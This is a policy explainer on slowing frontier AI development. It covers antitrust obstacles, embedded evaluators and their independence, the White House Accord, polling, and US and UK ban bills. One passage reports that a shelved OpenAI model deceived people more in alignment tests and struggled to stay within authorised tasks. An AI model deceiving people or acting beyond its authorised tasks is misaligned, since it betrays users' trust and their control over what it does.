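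| How companies slow down | Antitrust risk | What stops a company from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Low | Nothing |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Moderate | The contract |
| They sign a joint agreement | High | Little, since courts won't enforce an illegal agreement |
| They sign a joint agreement under an exemption passed by Congress | Low, within its terms | The agreement |
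| A statute orders all of them to stop | Very low | The law's penalties |

Even a public offer to slow down if competitors do the same carries some antitrust risk. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on an earnings call. An offer about safety is easier to defend than one about prices, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it.

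Amodei wants a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. An official's informal approval would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no antitrust immunity even if federal employees had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it.

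New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help more, and the two agencies have opened an inquiry into how to treat collaboration between competitors. But guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Congress could protect the companies more fully by passing a safe harbour, perhaps modelled on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, as an earlier Lawfare article describes.

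An antitrust exemption would allow companies to slow down together but would not require them to. A statute that required them to stop when a model reached a specified ability level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, but it does not help with the coordinated limits in Amodei's plan.

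A US antitrust waiver would not protect the companies under European competition law. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Constantin reports that the only informal safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### What the evaluators can see and say

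Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

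The redactions covered most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This purpose is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the point of pacing, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was still free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which of METR's conclusions depended on it.

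Outsiders with access can still correct a company's account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

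In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four organisations may notice more than one would, but they could all miss a problem that falls outside all four scopes.

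Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays for the work, though it says pooled or government money would be better, and Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but it would find it harder to publish a report that made its clients doubt a product it uses and helps them adopt.

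### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI showed the clearest restraint. In the week before Amodei's essay, it delayed a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned product on safety grounds without any legal order, but the loss was fairly small because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

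Other releases came quickly. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scoring nine points above its predecessor. By 18 November, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken it. That day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

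These companies were still competing hard, but a count of releases is a poor measure of pace. Many of the autumn's models were probably well under way before 12 September, and a slowdown that began then might not show until 2027. Four small updates can also add less capability than one large one. The public can't tell which models the companies kept back, or what they would have released without the promises.

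The promises are too vague to test. Amodei said that progress would "still seem fast", and that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If a company's capabilities were improving at twice their original rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the company could slow down by a quarter and truthfully say it had slowed, while still improving at one and a half times the original rate. To check such a promise, evaluators would need a limit fixed in advance, a shared way of measuring capability and access to unreleased models. They have some of the access, and Kaplan's work on measurement at Anthropic is a start, but none of the companies has announced a limit.

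### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made promises to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge in the Accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

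The Accord reaches further than Amodei's plan did in September because it includes Musk's AI company, xAI, through its new owner, SpaceX. Musk had praised Amodei's plan without promising to follow it. But the Accord's commitments are voluntary, and none of those reported limits how fast a company may train its models. The timetable is also odd, since companies may have to choose auditors a month before they know the standards.

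A voluntary promise can have some legal force. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, so a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would risk a lawsuit. But the ban on deception would not stop a company from openly withdrawing its promise and speeding up.

### Should companies set their own limits?

Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies technology companies, thinks Amodei is probably sincere but should not be in charge. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he also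 worries that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered no. METR itself has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

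METR's record is better than this criticism implies, because it has published findings that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

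But one candid review can't show what would happen if an evaluator's findings threatened a major product. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. A law could remedy only the second problem, by guaranteeing access, letting a regulator decide on redactions and paying evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies. Amodei could accept much of this, since he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. In June he had also said that governments should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He and Karpf disagree mainly about who should write the rules. Karpf argues that Anthropic favours regulation that gives it an advantage over its competitors.

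### Is it a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules or regulators to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics with very different politics now make a similar charge. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

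The suspicion is reasonable. If the leading companies agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, each would face less pressure to cut prices or spend more on chips, and a newcomer bound by the same limit could never overtake them. But a proposal can benefit its proposers and still reduce the danger, so it makes more sense to judge the terms than the motives. A genuine safety exemption could cover only safety limits and exclude any discussion of prices, wages or customers. It could also expire after a year or two, apply only to the largest developers, and require a government official to attend every meeting. Felstead wants conditions like these so that companies can't use the exemption as cover for ordinary collusion.

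The charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against a ban. Companies that wanted to capture their regulator would not ask it to outlaw the product they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build, and few have asked for a ban. The danger of capture is therefore a better argument against letting the companies coordinate privately than against the prohibitions that Sanders and Sobel have proposed.

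### Would the promises survive pressure from investors?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and Karpf said that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. The sale went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

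New shareholders can't just vote to make Anthropic go faster. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg*, an article in Fortune, explains that the founders control nearly every vote, together with a trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Investors still have influence because Anthropic needs their money for chips, and employees who own shares lose money when the price falls. The founders' control also means that a promise to slow down depends on a handful of people continuing to believe in it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research lasted less than a year, and it was far cheaper than a long slowdown would be. A legal duty would relieve the companies of some of this pressure, since investors can hardly punish one company for obeying a law that also binds its competitors.

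### Would a law made in haste be worse?

Companies can correct their own promises quickly, which is an advantage over a bad statute that can last for years. The government's record also gives some cause for concern. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was aimed at foreign users but cut off everyone.

Even a carefully considered rule can be weaker than it looks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as its best guess at an ideal system, that outside assessors enforce a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company just under that ceiling would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11). For three such companies, the combined risk would be about 30 percent if their risks were independent. Legislators in a hurry could easily adopt such a ceiling without calculating the yearly risk. The AI Futures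 Project warns that the system would need more preparation and might be hard to run competently.

That is a good argument for acting voluntarily while legislators prepare. The sponsors of the state laws on frontier AI went further in a September statement, calling coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The argument is weaker as a case against legislating at all, because Congress could start with something companies have already tried. A short law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would not need to define superintelligence, and the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI are already showing where it would need to be strict, especially on redactions and who pays. If Congress waits for a serious disaster, it will probably have to write the law in weeks.

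## Who supports a mandate, and could one pass?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and in some polls most support banning superintelligence, but few leading politicians do. Neither the American nor the British government supports the bill before its legislature, and each could probably block its bill.

### What do Americans want?

Someone can easily believe that AI is moving too fast and that it threatens human survival without believing that the government should ban or delay superintelligence, though people often treat these three beliefs as one.

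In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 wanted it kept under human control.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. When they had to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm others, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own, which is the main worry among supporters of a ban.

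Several polls have asked about a ban or a delay. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, published one. Common Dreams reported on another, in which the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described Sanders and Casar's bill to voters in the week after its announcement. A third, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, appears in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

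| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Support an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe? | Just under two-thirds support it |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
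| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose building it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of AI comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

Support for stopping is much lower in the last row, probably because Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown. Many people who prefer a slowdown would presumably support a pause if they could only answer yes or no. Data for Progress also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its 68 percent doesn't show how many people want the ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found, as Quinnipiac did, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

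People who worry about survival do not necessarily support a halt. In Quinnipiac's figures, 73 percent were concerned and 30 percent wanted to stop, so at least 59 percent of the concerned group did not choose stopping.

### Do costs or China change their minds?

Support for safety rules stays high even when a question mentions slower progress. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In an earlier Gallup poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, while 9 percent of all adults preferred faster development.

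A poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress suggests somewhat weaker support. In the group's *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 79 percent of registered voters wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before release. But only 57 percent wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress, according to the group's *Instead of Listening to Americans*. The two questions covered different policies, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole gap.

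Mentioning China does not seem to reverse the result either. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in 10 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. However, a government can be careful without banning anything. None of these questions covered whether the United States should stop if China carried on, or whether people would accept a halt that reduced their retirement savings.

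Voters also have other priorities. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, 28 percent named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent healthcare. All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 16 percent. A member of Congress who ignored AI would therefore lose few votes over that issue alone.

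Data centres are different because people can see them being built. In a Fox News poll, 70 percent of voters opposed one in their own community, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Many people who want rules doubt that the government can write good ones. A Fox News poll found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and AP-NORC found little confidence in either party on the issue. That could hurt a bill that relies on a new federal department. But Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so leaving the decision to them would hardly be more popular.

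### Who is for a halt in Washington?

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His main allies are progressives, including Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version of the data centre bill. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described five influential progressives, with Sanders at the centre, who had set themselves apart from the party's centrists by challenging data centres and political money from the AI industry.

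Other leading Democrats are much more cautious. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None supported a halt, and about half did not reply. Even Ocasio-Cortez's office declined to comment on stopping the technology. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, answered with a comment about energy policy, "A pause is fine — but then what?" That is also a fair question about the Sanders and Casar pause.

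On the right, Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement and, like Sanders, opposes data centres. In this year's campaign, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania supported a pause. These positions bring the two parties closer on construction. They are weak evidence of whether Republicans would vote to stop research, though 63 percent of Republican voters supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll.

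The coalition outside Congress is broader. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 statement, as did some faith leaders. Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical to AI. After discussing AI with the pope, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said it "must be developed in accordance with the principles" in the encyclical, a position well short of calling for a halt.

Some of the most alarming warnings come from current and former employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, thought the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, said no single company or country could solve the problem alone. Their warnings make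 the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction, but someone who accepts the danger may still oppose the bill.

### Who is against it?

President Trump is the most important opponent because he can veto legislation. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. He has since said he doesn't mind guardrails, so he might accept some rules, but he is unlikely to sign a ban on a technology he sees as something to win.

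Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Others, such as Castro's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, object to the ban itself.

Investors can also influence elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore funding both sides of the debate over regulation, but neither group was set up to campaign for a ban.

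### Who wants binding rules without a ban?

The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach" and had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between the United States and China. Khanna also wants an agreement with China, covering basic inspections and safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called for AI legislation "now".

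This position is probably closest to public opinion. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation, but its results are close to Quinnipiac's.

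### Support in Britain

ControlAI had been building support in Parliament long before Sobel introduced his bill. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its help, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

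In the September letter, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to support Sobel's ban and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians. The group is unusually broad, but it makes up only about 5 percent of the members of the two Houses.

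Even the human rights committee that Sobel chairs has not asked for a ban. Its September report called for a new AI law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

### Why won't the British government support the bill?

Ministers prefer to regulate AI where people use it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written question and answer in the Lords, sets out this policy, under which existing regulators handle most systems and the government takes "targeted action where required". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

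Narayan has also argued that a ban is unnecessary. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he claimed Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

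The legal half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission usually risks a lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law therefore does little to restrain a London team that runs its training abroad, whereas ControlAI's draft could make that work a crime.

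The practical half of the argument is stronger, but it also weakens one objection to the bill. If no company could build superintelligence in Britain anyway, Britain would lose very little by banning its development.

The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to press the government again in a debate on 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Mansfield had expected Lake to speak in a debate on 26 October, but the House of Commons' *Order Paper for 26 October 2026* (2026) lists no debate on AI. Debates like Lake's, on subjects that backbenchers choose, do not bind ministers. In a September letter, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", so it has not ruled out legislation.

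### Could the American bill pass?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so they will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings. Sanders has been the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate's health, education and labour committee. He may become its chairman, which would let him hold hearings on AI and jobs. But his data centre bill went to the Commerce Committee, and a ban on superintelligence would probably go there too.

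A hearing is much easier to get than a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Democrats will almost certainly have fewer. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if Democrats held 235 House seats and all of them voted for the ban, a House override would still need 55 Republican votes.

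Many Democrats would probably vote against the Sanders-Casar bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, fewer than half of the 218 votes needed for a House majority. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill without an official list of cosponsors. If they reintroduce it in January, the number of centrists and Republicans who cosponsor it will be a better guide to its chances than another opinion poll.

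### Could the British one?

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. Such bills can be debated on a few Fridays each session, but bills from MPs who won a ballot take priority. If time runs out before a debate, a single MP can block the bill that day by shouting "object". If there is a debate, opponents can keep talking until time runs out, and supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote to cut them off. The September letter had fewer than 100 signatories, and not all of them were MPs.

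Sobel's bill has almost no chance of passing unless the government gives it extra parliamentary time. Controversial private members' bills occasionally pass, as the Abortion Act 1967 did with that help. Even if Sobel's bill fails, it can push ministers toward a law of their own.

### Which narrower measures are more likely?

The most promising legislation in Britain is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government supports. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that ministers would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. He also promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Neither step would slow research, but MPs could use the bill to seek mandatory incident reports or emergency powers.

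The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further, and its proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It is also collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain could promote through the G20. Burnham has promised to develop a "new global code" on AI. A code would be easier to agree on than a ban but might have no legal force.

A deal is possible in the United States because AI companies want a single federal law to override state laws, and many Democrats want safety rules with penalties. A bill could offer both, for example by overriding some state laws while requiring frontier developers to admit outside evaluators, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies have already accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord, so they could not easily argue that auditing is impossible. The dispute would be over how much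 state law to give up in return.

States can also act without Trump's signature. New York has passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, according to Axios. Of these measures, the moratorium comes closest to a halt, but it stops construction in only one state, and companies can build elsewhere.

The prospects in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Main obstacle | Prospects by the end of 2027 |
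|---|---|---|
| US ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Trump's veto and too few votes | Very unlikely |
| US duty to admit evaluators and report incidents | Dispute over state laws | Possible |
| More state or local pauses on data centres | Lost jobs and tax revenue | Likely |
| UK ban on superintelligence | Government opposition | Very unlikely |
| UK duties to protect essential services from AI incidents | Disagreement over scope | Likely |
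| UK power to stop a dangerous model | Ministers have not agreed to it | Possible |

A disaster could change these odds quickly. Otherwise, supporters of an American ban will probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thinks Democrats are making "a big strategic error" by not leading on AI. He warned that JD Vance, the Republican vice president, could get ahead of most of them by supporting a data centre moratorium.
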